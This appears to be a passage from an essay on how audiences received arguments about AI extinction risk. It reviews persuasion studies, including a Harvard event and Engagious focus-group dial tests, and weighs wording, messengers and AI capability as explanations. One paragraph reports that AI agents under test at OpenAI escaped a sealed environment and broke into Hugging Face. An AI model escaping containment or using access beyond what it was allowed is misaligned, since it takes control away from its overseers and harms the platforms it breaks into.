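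Wilson concluded that it is easy to influence people's views of the danger. His design can't establish that. Everybody read something alarming, so there was no group to compare them with, and he asked them outright how the text had changed them. Twenty of the hundred were his own friends and relatives. He also cited a "moderate" effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had worked, but the figure measures how far the four texts differed from one another. It follows directly from his comparison between them:

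√(1.67 × 3 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.228

Here 1.67 is the test statistic for differences between the texts, 3 is the number of texts minus one, and 96 is the number of readers minus the number of texts. Differences this large occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time, so his experiment doesn't show that any text was better than another.

The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average. The text on goals and resources had the lowest, and it presented the explanation that Omohundro and the Singularity Institute had worked hardest to develop. If a larger study got the same result, it would mean that the most rigorous part of the case is also the least persuasive to newcomers.

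In the text on expert opinion, Wilson told readers that most AI researchers in a large survey put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. This text has its own problem, because the figure is alarming to someone who had never thought about the matter but might reassure someone who already feared a 20 per cent chance.

Experts are harder to persuade. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI specialists each read one of several pieces on AI safety and mostly liked it. The most popular was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an insider who co-wrote the field's leading textbook and writes clearly. The readers' average concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

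Views shifted much further among a live audience at Harvard. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The event included a talk, a conversation presenting two sides, and audience questions. The median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Estimates changed most among people who had known least about the subject.

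This is a large shift for one event, and it suggests that an hour or two of argument can change people's views in a way that a headline can't. But people who choose to attend an event about human extinction are unusual, and half of these already put the chance at 50 per cent or more beforehand. There was no comparison group, and the researchers asked again immediately afterwards, before anyone had gone home and discussed it with a sceptic.

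The most revealing test for the history of the argument was a non-randomised one from July 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It began with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first version told them to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

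Before the next round in August, details came out about how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their supposedly sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible.

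Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged in the script that the subject sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Participants in the second round brought up *2001*, *I, Robot* and *Terminator* unprompted. In 2004 a comparison with *I, Robot* had mostly started arguments about the film, but by 2026 people were using the comparison to make sense of something that had happened.

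### Wording, messengers and machines

The early advocates and their critics gave three kinds of reason for the poor reception, which lead to different predictions. The advocates may have explained the danger badly, the wrong people may have explained it, or perhaps no explanation could have been received much better while computers were so obviously stupid.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
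|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A better text changes more minds, whoever wrote it and whatever AI can do. | Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern. Trippenbach and colleagues found large differences between themes. | Wilson's four texts did not differ reliably. AI experts hardly moved. |
| Messengers | The same claim does better when respected people make it. | Joy's fame in 2000. The one-sentence statement of 2023. | Engagious found that warnings from company heads failed with conservatives. |
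| No capable AI | The same claim does better once machines do alarming things. | The change around Sherman. The Hugging Face script. | ChatGPT did not start a surge of searches about extinction. In 2006, 42 per cent of Pew's respondents already feared losing control. |

Wording is the weakest of the three explanations for why so few people believed the argument. By 2006 two excellent short versions existed, Bostrom's paperclips and Yudkowsky's line about atoms, and widespread concern did not follow. That isn't a fair test of wording, since one appeared in conference proceedings and the other in a draft chapter on a mailing list. But in the experiments of the 2020s, where people did read the texts, the differences between good explanations were small.

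Wording better explains why people who paid attention misunderstood the argument. McCullagh in 2001 and Sherman in 2026, for example, both described the machine as having a grudge. None of the tests above required participants to restate the argument, so a clear text might greatly improve comprehension without these tests showing it.

The case that the messenger mattered is strong for officials. A congressional charter cited Joy, and the UN answered the signatories of 2023 in under two weeks. Yudkowsky's institute made a far more detailed case but got neither kind of response. Ordinary people were less impressed by well-known names, at least by 2026, when many had come to distrust the AI companies. In the five-country survey, 42 per cent believed that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent believed they did.

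Arrogance is the part of this explanation that critics argued about most, but there is no good test of it. A test would present the same case for AGI risk humbly to some listeners and arrogantly to others, then compare the results. The experiment would cost little, but until somebody runs it, the evidence consists of a few cases of people who were put off and a few of people who listened anyway, such as Moshe Looks.

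More capable AI explains the most about the change in reception, partly because it also accounts for much of the change in who gave the warnings. Hinton signed a statement only after seeing what the systems of 2023 could do, and Selman had already described colleagues changing their minds when machines began to see and hear. If better AI produced the better messengers, some of their success was due to the AI.

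That explanation is incomplete, though. ChatGPT was as capable a machine as most people had ever used, yet for nearly three years it did little to make them look up extinction. Its helpfulness may even have reassured them. Engagious's participants seem to have been moved specifically by a machine doing harm that its makers hadn't intended, not simply by a clever machine. Advocates in the 2000s had no such case to show. Leitl and the anonymous researcher in *Wired News* asked for running code, which better prose couldn't replace.

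McCullagh's article would probably have been kinder if the 2001 campaign had been more modest and better written, but Halevy would still have told him that he wasn't concerned at all.

The Pew survey of 2006 is awkward for this view, because a large share of respondents, 42 per cent, believed in a loss of control that no machine had yet demonstrated. The version they accepted started from systems they already depended on, such as power grids and surveillance cameras. Advocates of the AGI argument would probably have found more listeners if they had started there too, but they would have been making a different argument. Gwynne Kostin, who ran web communications for the Department of Homeland Security, concluded that people needed more backups that didn't rely on technology. Such backups would help in a hurricane but wouldn't do much against a machine that could outthink the people using them.
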